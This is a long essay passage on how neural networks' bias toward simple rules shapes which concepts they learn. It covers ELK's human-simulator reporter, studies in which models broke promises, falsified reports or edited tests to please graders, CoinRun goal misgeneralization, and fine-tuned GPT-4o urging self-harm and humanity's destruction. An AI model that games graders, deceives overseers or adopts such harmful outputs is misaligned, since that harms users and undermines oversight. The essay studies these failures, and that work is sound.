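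A weaker AI system's mistakes are usually not random. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained a stronger system on labels from a weaker one to study what might happen when people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A stronger system that copied the weaker one perfectly would recover none of the performance gap between them, and one that did as well as if it had trained on correct labels would recover all of it.

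The students did better than their teachers. On language tasks with the widest gap, where a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, ordinary training recovered about 25% of the gap. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to favor the student's own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's, which raised the figure to nearly 80%. Ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

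Simplicity may be part of the explanation, if the teacher's mistakes are harder for the student to describe than the right answers. Another part is the student's existing knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats the effect as drawing out features from the strong model's latent knowledge. A student that already distinguishes dolphins from fish may need only a few labels to connect the word "fish" with the right group. But if the teacher labels every dolphin a fish, the student can also learn that exception. Its answers will then match the teacher's labels more closely, but they will be wrong about dolphins.

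## Learning what people meant or how they judge

Even if nobody had ever mislabeled an animal, the record of what people call fish would fit two different rules, "is a fish" and "is something people would call a fish". The second rule always fits, because the record consists of what people called things. The two rules disagree only about new cases that would fool people, such as a convincing plastic trout.

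If the record contains mistakes, the rule about people's judgments fits it better, because that rule predicts the mistakes too. A two-part code that uses the rule "is a fish" has to list the mistakes as exceptions, which isn't necessary with the rule "is something people would call a fish".

"Is a fish" is shorter in English than "is judged by people to be a fish", but a machine would need a description of fish to apply the first phrase and a description of how people judge to apply the second. A machine that has already learned to predict people in general may need very little extra code for the second.

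For some concepts the difference hardly matters. A song is popular if enough people like it, and a court's decision can make someone a child's legal mother. But a plastic trout isn't a fish, no matter how many people think it is. If the rule about people's judgments were the simplest, the constitutive reading would imply that the plastic trout is a fish.

### Four explanations of a cigarette

The same ambiguity affects attempts to learn what people want by watching what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behavior and infers a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person values it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to infer this function correctly.

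They assume that the program can already predict what the person will do in every situation, so it can't learn anything by watching longer. It still has to divide the behavior, π, into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and bad habits. A split fits if p(R) = π.

Take a man who says he wants to quit smoking but accepts a cigarette whenever a friend offers one. He has two possible actions, and at least four splits fit what he does:

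| Split | Reward for accepting | Reward for refusing | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Accepts, whatever the rewards are |
| Weak-willed | 0 | 1 | Usually takes the action with the higher reward, but gives in to cigarettes |

All four predict that he will accept, but they differ on how to help him. On the rational split, a helpful machine would give him cigarettes. On the indifferent split, nothing would help, because he doesn't want anything. The anti-rational split matches the weak-willed one on cigarettes only by accident, since it also implies that he hates his lunch, his friends and everything else he chooses.

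Anyone can construct the first three splits for any behavior. The rational split gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Reversing the signs of the rewards and the planner's preference produces the anti-rational split, and the indifferent planner contains a description of the behavior. Every reward function fits every behavior if it is paired with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without assumptions about the planner, a machine has no safe way to act on its guess. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest possible.

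One might expect simplicity to exclude the odd splits, but the proof shows otherwise. Any split that fits already contains a description of the behavior, because applying its planner to its reward function produces π. Getting from π to one of the three odd splits then takes only a few more lines of code. So for some small constant c, and for every split (p, R) that fits,

K(odd split) ≤ K(p, R) + c

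where K is Kolmogorov complexity. The odd splits are therefore within c bits of the simplest split. Reversing the signs also takes very little code, so a person's real wants and their exact opposite, each with its own planner, differ in complexity by at most c bits.

Like any program length, c depends on the programming language, and a language could be rigged to favor the true split. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is small in it. This definition excludes rigged languages only by appealing to a sense of what is reasonable, but their critics' argument depends more on a special language than theirs does.

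The theorem allows the weak-willed split to be the simplest of all, which it could be if the shortest way to describe the man's behavior is to describe his wants and weaknesses. It would then be simpler than the odd splits by at most c bits, though even a small difference can make it many times more probable under the Solomonoff prior.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible splits are much longer than the odd ones. One of their arguments is that a sensible split has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the behavior already includes such details, so every split has to account for them. Their better argument is that cultures, and people within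 a culture, disagree about what counts as rational. Choosing a particular sensible split means taking a side in those disagreements, and the behavior doesn't contain the information about which side to take.

To recover what someone wants, a program therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which wants are likely or what roughly rational behavior looks like. The usual one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person. This assumption rules out the anti-rational split, but it also makes the man's repeated lapses strong evidence that he wants to smoke. A milder approach starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit regular mistakes. One could also assume that people usually know what they want and say so. That assumption can't come from observation either, because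 his statements are behavior too, and an indifferent planner can account for them. People often agree about one another's wants and weaknesses, so they probably share assumptions of this kind.

Labeling is also behavior, with what a speaker means in place of the reward and her way of judging in place of the planner. A teacher who calls trout fish might mean "not a fish" by the word and apply it wrongly every time. That explanation fits her labels as well as the ordinary one and is only slightly longer. A defender of the evidential reading can dismiss it by assuming that people usually apply their own words correctly, which nearly everyone would accept. But this assumption isn't a preference for simplicity, and it doesn't determine which labels are mistaken.

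### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of the problem in which the machine has information that the people who label its data lack. An AI system operates the doors, alarms and other devices of a vault that holds a diamond. For each plan it considers, it predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted videos for these plans look perfect, but to predict them accurately, the system must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

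The owners would like to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They add a reporter, a program that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language, and train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened. At least two reporters would answer all these questions correctly:

- The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's calculations. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
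- The human simulator ignores most of the calculations. It takes the plan and the predicted video and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If the AI system finds a plan that would fool everyone, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. People's mistakes in the training data would favor the simulator, but even without mistakes, the two would fit the data equally well.

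A preference for short programs is less likely to favor the translator the more the predictor's categories differ from ours. The simulator's length depends only on people, because it has to contain a model of everything a person knows and a way of reasoning with it. The translator only has to locate a few human concepts in calculations the predictor has already done, but its length depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, finding a diamond in that representation may be easy. If it works with molecules, atoms or fields, each further step away from everyday objects can make the translation longer. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to this, so the simulator could be shorter than the translator for a sufficiently alien predictor.

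They then look for other features that might distinguish the simulator from the translator. The simulator has to reason through the whole scene to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse the predictor's work, so limiting computation might favor the translator. They consider this more promising, but a very large predictor can also make the translator slow. The limit helps only if the training questions require hard reasoning that the translator can avoid, and neither reporter may be able to solve the hardest problems, such as breaking a code.

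Another idea is to penalize reporters that rely on later steps in the predictor's calculations, since the predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out the final video. But a careful robber might tamper with the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is not yet settled. The penalty could then favor a reporter that reports what people will believe over one that reports what happens to the diamond.

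In a later contest for new ideas, some entrants noticed that the simulator gives the same answer about any two situations that look alike on camera, while the translator distinguishes them. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers at random.

Better labels help only up to a point. Suppose one person operates the vault, tries to fool another who is watching, and supplies the labels. A reporter that simulates the person watching will now make mistakes, but one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of will not. If AI assistants help the operator invent better tricks, a simulation of a viewer with the same help will fit the new labels. Each improvement excludes simulations of less informed judges, but a simulation of whoever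 is best informed still fits the labels, and it is wrong only about facts that nobody involved can detect.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. Their examples therefore show that nobody has a convincing argument that the translator is always simpler, not that the simulator usually is. The evidential reading could still be right, because it requires simplicity to be a reliable sign, not an infallible one. But nobody knows how often the translator would be simpler, and the failures would come in the cases where people most need the reporter, because they can't check its answers.

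### The most coherent answers

Some researchers have tried to avoid human labels altogether. If a model knows the answers to a set of questions, the true answers should fit together better than most false ones, so one could look for the most coherent set. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does this with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long for more than a thousand examples, so the algorithm builds one gradually. It labels a few examples at random and fixes any contradictions among them. Then it repeatedly labels another example, fixes any new contradictions and decides whether to keep the label according to how coherent the whole set is. It starts with only a few examples because a search that begins with random labels for every example often gets stuck with a poor set.

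*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied the method to the values of different groups. The experimenters gave a language model examples of a group's opinions and tested how well it predicted the group's other opinions. On survey questions from around the world, the model was right 71.7% of the time with examples labeled by the algorithm and 71.2% with correctly labeled ones. Examples whose labels were as accurate as the algorithm's but less coherent didn't work as well. The method improved predictions considerably for Turkey and Jordan, didn't improve them significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and made them worse for Brazil.

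This is impressive, but coherence alone can't determine whose answers the algorithm finds. The people of Turkey and Jordan disagree on some questions, so there must be more than one coherent set of answers. The beliefs of a person who trusts the vault's camera are coherent too. If the camera shows a diamond, that person believes that the diamond is there, that nobody has stolen it and that the alarm worked. An algorithm that looks for coherence may find these beliefs instead of the truth, particularly if the model has had a lot of practice predicting what people say.

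### Developers and graders

Language models now provide evidence about which kind of rule training favors. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model to produce outputs that score well with a grader, usually automated. If the grader always rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished learning what people meant from learning how they judge by changing what models believed about their graders. The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The more a model's behavior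 follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking they consider it. The rival authority matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users wanted the same thing.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then either break the promise or fail to complete a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if those preferences were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. It also grew in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports, and in tests about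 trivial matters such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks.

The early and late versions learned from the same documents, so even if those documents favored one authority by being more believable, that wouldn't explain why the gap grew. Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that had learned, through another group's training, to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. In the simplest coding test, it shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

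Their evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from one run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might mean only that the documents hadn't worked. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every such training run produces reward-seekers.

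Simplicity could explain why a model learns to do what the grader rewards, since that one rule covers every task, whereas the developers' intentions differ from task to task. *Physics of RL* supports part of this explanation with a toy mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety can make it dominate even if it starts out very improbable. But a rule can also spread because it gets more reward. If a grader sometimes rewards the wrong thing, a model that follows the grader scores higher than one that follows the developers' intentions. The two rules then don't fit the training equally well, so simplicity isn't needed to explain the result.

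Telling these explanations apart requires measuring what training selects for. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Most earlier arguments about these pressures were qualitative.

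### A guarantee from easy cases

It would be better to have a guarantee that a reporter trained on easy cases is safe on harder ones. Suppose a training method guaranteed that its reporters never answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that each one answers "yes" in at least one case beyond those that people could label. Even one new case would be useful, because the trainers could add it to their data, train another reporter and repeat. If they could always find a predictor whose calculations contained something useful about the remaining cases, the process would stop only when it had answered every question correctly.

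The right way to extend a concept can depend on what people care about, even if the original data consists only of easy factual questions. Imagine that a robotic surgeon turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks perfect, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth, and it starves. Mirroring a diamond would do its owner no harm. Mirroring is as simple to describe as moving or rotating, which would harm neither the dog nor the diamond. A system that knew chemistry well could predict that the dog would starve, but it would still have to decide whether a dog with perfect organs counts as healthy. Labels for ordinary dogs don't settle this, because all the healthy ones could digest their food.

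If the data contain no information about what people value, it is hard to see how any method could extend "healthy" and "in the vault" correctly to such cases. This suggests, but does not prove, that no method can have both guarantees.

Probability theory supports part of this argument. A reporter's own answers can't add information to the labels it learned from. Updating correctly on those labels by Bayes' rule already takes into account everything they imply, so the repeated training is at best a slow way to do a single calculation. The result depends on how much the original labels imply, given the starting assumptions. A defender of simplicity can say that those assumptions supply the missing information, because a preference for simple rules yields an answer in every case. But that preference can't provide the safety guarantee, because a reporter that must never be wrong about "yes"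 can't say "yes" in a new case where the easy labels are compatible with either answer.

A weaker guarantee avoids this difficulty but makes repetition unreliable. If each round has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that every answer is right falls below half after 69 rounds. Even reliable repetition might not achieve much. For example, a program that classifies essays by topic could learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of a text. It would handle new essays in every round, forever, without learning anything about a new topic.

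The most practical reply is that a reporter doesn't need to give every question a definite answer. If someone takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, the reporter can answer "ambiguous". A system that chooses among plans can then avoid plans with ambiguous outcomes and pick one that clearly leaves the diamond in place. Christiano and colleagues likewise limit their problem to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers.

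The reporter still has to detect which cases are ambiguous. One sign is that a case separates features that always occurred together in the training data. If every licensed pilot in the data was experienced and every unlicensed pilot was inexperienced, a reporter could decline to answer whether an experienced pilot without a license may fly. But some such separations are harmless, and a reporter that declined whenever anything was new would rarely be useful. It couldn't confirm that a diamond was in the vault if the diamond lay at an angle that wasn't in the training data. To distinguish a new angle, which doesn't matter, from mirroring a dog, which does, the reporter needs some information about what people value, although probably much less than it would need to answer every question.

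Declining to answer also works better for someone choosing a plan than for someone judging what has already happened. The vault's owner can choose a plan that doesn't raise the question, but the California court couldn't, because the child had already been born.

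## What neural networks treat as simple

Premise 5 requires trained systems to prefer simple rules, by the same measure of simplicity that determines which rule is correct. No known measure is free of arbitrary choices, but we can still pick one, such as program length on an ordinary computer, and test whether neural networks prefer rules that are simple by that measure. They roughly do, with some large exceptions.

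### From parameters to functions

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding, using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It works in layers, and between layers it applies a fixed curve called an activation function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training usually relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors on the training examples.

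Many networks have more parameters than training examples, so a great many parameter settings fit the examples perfectly. Classical statistics predicts that such a network will pick up accidents of its examples and do badly on new cases. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers gave random labels to a standard collection of images. Networks memorized these labels in not much more time than they needed to learn the correct ones. Yet networks trained on correct labels usually do well on new images, even though they can also fit random labels.

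Something other than fit must favor the rules that work. It could be gradient descent, which might steer toward some solutions over others. Valle Pérez and colleagues looked instead at the parameter-function map, which matches each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes with it. Many settings give the same function. If two functions both fit the data and one has a million times as many settings as the other, almost any search through the settings is more likely to end at the one with more. The map depends on the network's architecture, meaning its layers, connections and activation function.

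If someone picks the parameters at random, the probability of getting a function f obeys a limit of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. When a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, much as each extra bit of program halves a program's weight in the Solomonoff prior. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so Valle Pérez and colleagues list the function's outputs and measure how well a standard compression method shrinks the list.

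The formula sets only an upper limit. It implies that complex functions are rare, but a particular simple function can be rare too.

### Seven yes/no inputs

The toy table of mothers had three yes/no features, eight cases and 256 possible labelings. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied the same kind of problem with seven yes/no features, which gives 128 cases and 2^128 possible labelings, or about 3 × 10^38. Their network had two layers of 40 ReLU units each between input and output, and could express almost all of these labelings.

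They drew as many as ten billion random settings and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up again and again, though probably none would have come up twice if all functions were equally likely. A curve fitted to the counts suggests that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The outputs of all the common functions compressed well. Other measures of complexity, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results, though the measures did not agree on every function.

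This left open whether the bias explains why networks do well on new cases. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier researchers could not change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their success. They weakened the bias by using an S-shaped activation function called tanh and drawing the initial parameters from a wider range, which makes complex functions more common. They trained a strongly biased network and a weakly biased one on 64 of the 128 cases until each got all 64 right, and then tested them on the other 64.

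About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training cases. A learner that picks one of them at random gets half the remaining cases wrong on average, for the same reason that a vote among the sixteen extensions of "mother" always ties. The strongly biased network did far better than chance when the correct function was simple, and the weakly biased network did significantly worse than the strongly biased one. Both networks did badly when the correct function was very complex.

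Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased network produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as an average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the network still produced mostly complex ones. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function roughly halves with each extra bit, which cancels the doubling, so no level of complexity dominates.

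Mingard and colleagues examined three correct functions closely. For these, the function that the strongly biased network found most often fit all 64 training cases and was typically simpler than the correct one. So the simplest function that fit the data was not the correct one, at least by their measure, even though a strong preference for simplicity improved the network's guesses on average. This is roughly what we would expect on the evidential reading.

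Mingard and colleagues also tested how much of the preference for simple functions comes from gradient descent. They estimated each function's starting probability from random settings of the parameters, then applied Bayes' rule. The resulting predictions closely matched what trained networks did, so the parameter-function map seems to account for most of the bias in these small networks. They think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that training introduces.

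They suggest there may be a fruitful link with Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg doubts it, because any predictor favors simplicity by some measure. He finds it interesting that a network's bias resembles that of a popular compression method, but he doesn't think this means the network approximates a universal standard. He seems right, and the useful question is where the bias of real networks differs from a preference for shorter programs.

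### Parity

The parity of a list of yes/no inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are "yes" and 0 otherwise. A very short program can compute it. For seven inputs, the program can list all 128 outputs in binary counting order by writing 0 and then, seven times, appending a copy of everything written so far with each digit flipped: 01, 0110, 01101001 and so on.

Majority, which is 1 if more than half the inputs are "yes", has a program about as long as the one for parity. Both programs count the "yes" inputs and differ only in what they do with the count. But the two functions are very different for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Changing any one input changes the parity, whereas it changes the majority only when the count is close to half. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that a transformer that fits a function as sensitive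 as parity must have its parameters in a very steep minimum, where small changes to them quickly spoil its answers. In experiments, the minimum for parity became steeper as the inputs got longer, while the one for majority did not change significantly. A steep minimum takes up little room among the possible parameter settings, so a search is less likely to find it.

According to *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025), a modest number of examples is enough to identify a parity function, but large classes of algorithms cannot do it in a reasonable time, although the standard method for solving systems of linear equations can. Gradient descent can also learn any parity with a network designed to carry out that method, so the difficulty lies in the networks people ordinarily use.

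Networks also have no trouble expressing parity. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) builds the parity of n inputs from n − 1 copies of a single two-input rule, arranged like a knockout tournament. Yet the number of steps gradient descent needs to learn the class of parities grows faster than any fixed power of n. Some versions are easier to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites proofs that networks can learn parities under certain uneven distributions of inputs, and that two-layer networks can learn parities that depend on only a few inputs.

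In the toy table, the women who provided the egg are those for whom A differs from C, which is the parity of A and C. If developers describe each woman to a network by A, B and C, "gave birth" is a single input and "provided the egg" is a parity of two. If they use A*, B and C instead, "provided the egg" is the single input and "gave birth" is the parity. Networks can easily learn a parity of two inputs, but they need a hidden layer to do it, which a single-input rule doesn't require. The choice between "green" and "grue" therefore recurs when developers choose which features to give the network.

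In this table, C is "no" in all four cases of past use. If the developers encode "no" as 0, then C contributes nothing to the output in any training example, and plain gradient descent never changes the parameters that multiply it. The network's output for Anna Johnson and Crispina Calvert then depends partly on the random values those parameters had before training.

### Changing the activation function

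In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues tested how much the bias toward simplicity depends on a network's design. They gave networks random parameters and used several measures of how complex each network's output was over a grid of inputs. One measure was frequency, meaning how rapidly the output rises and falls as the inputs change. ReLU networks almost always produced smooth, simple patterns, however many layers they had and however large their parameters were. Networks that used tanh or sine instead of ReLU produced much more complex patterns as the number of layers or the size of the parameters increased.

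Connections that let information skip a layer made the functions simpler, while multiplying internal signals together, as transformers do, made them more complex. Widening the layers had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It produced patterns like white noise, and they found it practically useless as a learner.

Teney and colleagues then trained networks on a task that separates this kind of simplicity from program length. The network receives several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and must decide whether their sum, divided by M, leaves a remainder of at most half of M. The programs for M = 10, M = 7 and M = 4 are identical except for one number, but as the sum increases, the correct answer alternates faster when M is smaller. ReLU networks solved only the version with M = 10. With M = 7 and M = 4, they could learn every training example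 and still fail on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the researchers had adjusted the scale of the signals.

A preference for short programs would hardly distinguish these three tasks, so ReLU networks must have a different preference. Roughly, they favor functions whose output changes slowly as the input changes. Such functions often have short programs, which would explain why the two measures agree so well on random networks, but a function with a short program need not change slowly.

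Untrained language models show the same dependence on design. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, random parameters and had it generate sequences of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The sequences were fairly repetitive and easy to compress. Changing the activation function to ReLU made them simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex.

A year later, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used a computer to search for the best activation function for each of many tasks. For classifying images, one search found a curve very close to those engineers already use. For data in tables, such as records with dates and categories, the search often found irregular curves that favor more complex functions. These curves closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, an older method that usually does better on such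 data. Similar images usually have the same label, but a small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can matter a great deal. Researchers developed the standard designs largely by trial and error on images, so it isn't surprising that they suit images best.

This is a problem for premise 5, because many concepts are more like tables than pictures. Whether a legal rule applies can depend on a single signature or a birthday. A network biased toward giving similar cases similar labels will tend to smooth over such distinctions, even if a lawyer can state them in a sentence.

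### Addition on a clock

Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus" has a real counterpart in experiments that train neural networks on arithmetic. In addition modulo 27, numbers wrap around after 26, as hours do on a clock, so 20 + 10 is 3. Researchers train a network on some of the 729 possible sums and test it on the rest.

Networks trained on tasks like this often go through two stages. First they get every training sum right and nearly all the others wrong. After many more training steps on the same sums, they start to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. A network in the first stage has learned something like quus. The training examples are the same in both stages, so they cannot distinguish addition from the rule the network learned first.

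Teney and colleagues found in 2025 that ReLU networks either went through this delay or never learned modular addition. Their automated search for a better activation function found a curve resembling a sine wave, and networks that used it learned the task about ten times faster, with essentially no delay. The curve probably suits the task because sine waves and modular addition both repeat at regular intervals. The best frequency varied between versions of the task.

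Kripke imagined a Martian who might find quus simpler than plus. Similarly, one neural network can learn general addition easily while another learns it only after long training, although people would write the same short definition of addition for both. The activation function also mattered beyond addition. Across 22 arithmetical and similar tasks, networks using a single activation function designed for all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU networks. But some networks with specially designed activation functions got worse at new sums when trained for too long, which did not happen to ReLU networks that had learned to add. Teney and colleagues could not explain this.

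### When several features predict the label

Training data often contains several features that each predict the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built such a dataset by joining pairs of pictures. Every image in one class showed a handwritten zero and a car, and every image in the other showed a handwritten one and a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, but the digits were easier to distinguish. After training, shuffling the vehicles among the images made essentially no difference to the networks' outputs, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

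A network that used both halves would have been more robust, and the networks were large enough to use both. In another of their datasets, the networks relied on the simple feature alone, even though it could give the right answer at most 95% of the time and the more complex features could give it every time. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary it needs to separate the classes. This is yet another measure, and it has little to do with program length.

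Which feature a network relies on also depends on its activation function. In a similar test with ten classes, Teney and colleagues found in 2025 that a ReLU network relied entirely on the digits and did no better than chance on the photographs. A different activation function shifted the network toward the photographs for a while, but with enough training it came to rely mainly on the digits again.

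*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) offers a theory of when networks give up a simple feature for a more complex one. It treats training as a search for the shortest two-part code. Suppose a color rule takes 50 bits to describe and 0.3 bits per label to correct, while a shape rule takes 500 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per label to correct. The shape rule takes 450 more bits to describe but saves 0.2 bits per label, so its total code is shorter after 2,250 examples.

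They tested this with handwritten digits that a network had to sort into small and large. The digits' colors also predicted the answer, though less reliably than their shapes. In another version, the images carried watermarks that revealed which batch they came from, and a network could improve its predictions by memorizing enough of these watermarks. As the number of training images grew, networks switched from color to shape in the first version and from shape to watermarks in the second. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data therefore helped at first, by leading networks to stop relying on color, but eventually made them depend on watermarks that would mislead them on images from a new source.

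This result supports premise 5 less strongly than it seems to, even though two-part codes are a respectable way to measure simplicity. Marty and colleagues measured a rule's length by a learner's errors rather than by writing a program. They trained the same kind of learner on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up its excess errors until it had mastered that feature. A rule is simple in this sense if the network learns it from few examples. The experiment shows that networks choose consistently by a measure derived from their own learning, and another kind of learner could rank the same rules differently.

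What a network treats as simple also changes with training. Marty and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on varied data can learn some complex rules easily because it has the necessary parts. For a large language model, simplicity would then depend on the training text as well as the model's design. Models still seem to use whatever is easiest. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes how a language model's errors fall as soon as it recognizes a familiar phrase or sentence pattern, even if it has not learned what the passage means. The paper proposes finding the examples that a smaller model learns slowly and repeating or rephrasing them during training.

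According to Marty and colleagues' theory, adding data makes a network switch rules only when one rule predicts the labels better than another. More examples of traditional families would therefore never move a network from "gave birth" to "provided the egg", because both rules fit those families equally well.

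## Trained systems that extended a concept in a simple but unintended way

Researchers have built training data to fit more than one rule, then tested the trained systems on cases where the rules give different answers. These tests show which rule a system learned. Showing that the system learned the rule because it was simple takes more evidence, which few experiments provide.

### The coin at the end of the level

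CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. At least three goals fit this training equally well: get the coin, go right, and go to the wall.

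When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. To test whether the agent was trying to reach the end wall or just move right, they then let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

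The agent had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated how much reward was still to come. The estimates peaked just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. So the part that estimated reward had learned something closer to "go to the wall", while the part that chose actions had learned "go right", although both had trained on the same levels. If each part learned the simplest rule that fit, then what counted as simplest differed between them.

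Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels, and 2% of that is 2,000. An agent that always goes right misses the coin in many such levels, so a two-part code for "go right" would need a list of several hundred exceptions. A longer rule that mentions the coin would easily be worth its extra length. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location.

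They suggest two reasons why an agent might learn an unintended goal. The goal may depend on simpler features, or the agent may achieve parts of it more often, which makes progress easier. "Go right" has both advantages, because the agent doesn't need to recognize a coin and can move right from the first step. The experiment doesn't show which advantage mattered.

In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Go to the yellow thing" is no shorter than "go to the line", which suggests that a rule's length in ordinary language did not determine which one the agent learned. The preference for color must have come from the network or the way it received the images.

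### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger case in 2025, in a paper that *Nature* published in January 2026. They took OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model and trained it further on a narrow set of examples of insecure code, a process called fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

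The training examples were all about code, so they fit both "write insecure code" and "behave badly". The narrow rule resembles grue, since a model that follows it behaves badly on one subject and well on all others. "Behave badly" has no such boundary, so someone who thinks learners prefer simple rules might have predicted the result. But GPT-4o behaved well before this training, and the broad rule changes its answers to far more questions than the narrow one does.

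Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue that models learn the broad rule because it is easier. They measured efficiency, meaning how well a model fits the training data for a given amount of change to its parameters, and stability, meaning how well the fit survives small disturbances to those parameters. The broad solution did better on both. To get a model to learn the narrow rule, they had to add a penalty for changing its behavior on other subjects. Like the steepness that makes parity hard for transformers, these measures show how easily a particular network reaches a rule, which need not match the length of a program for it.

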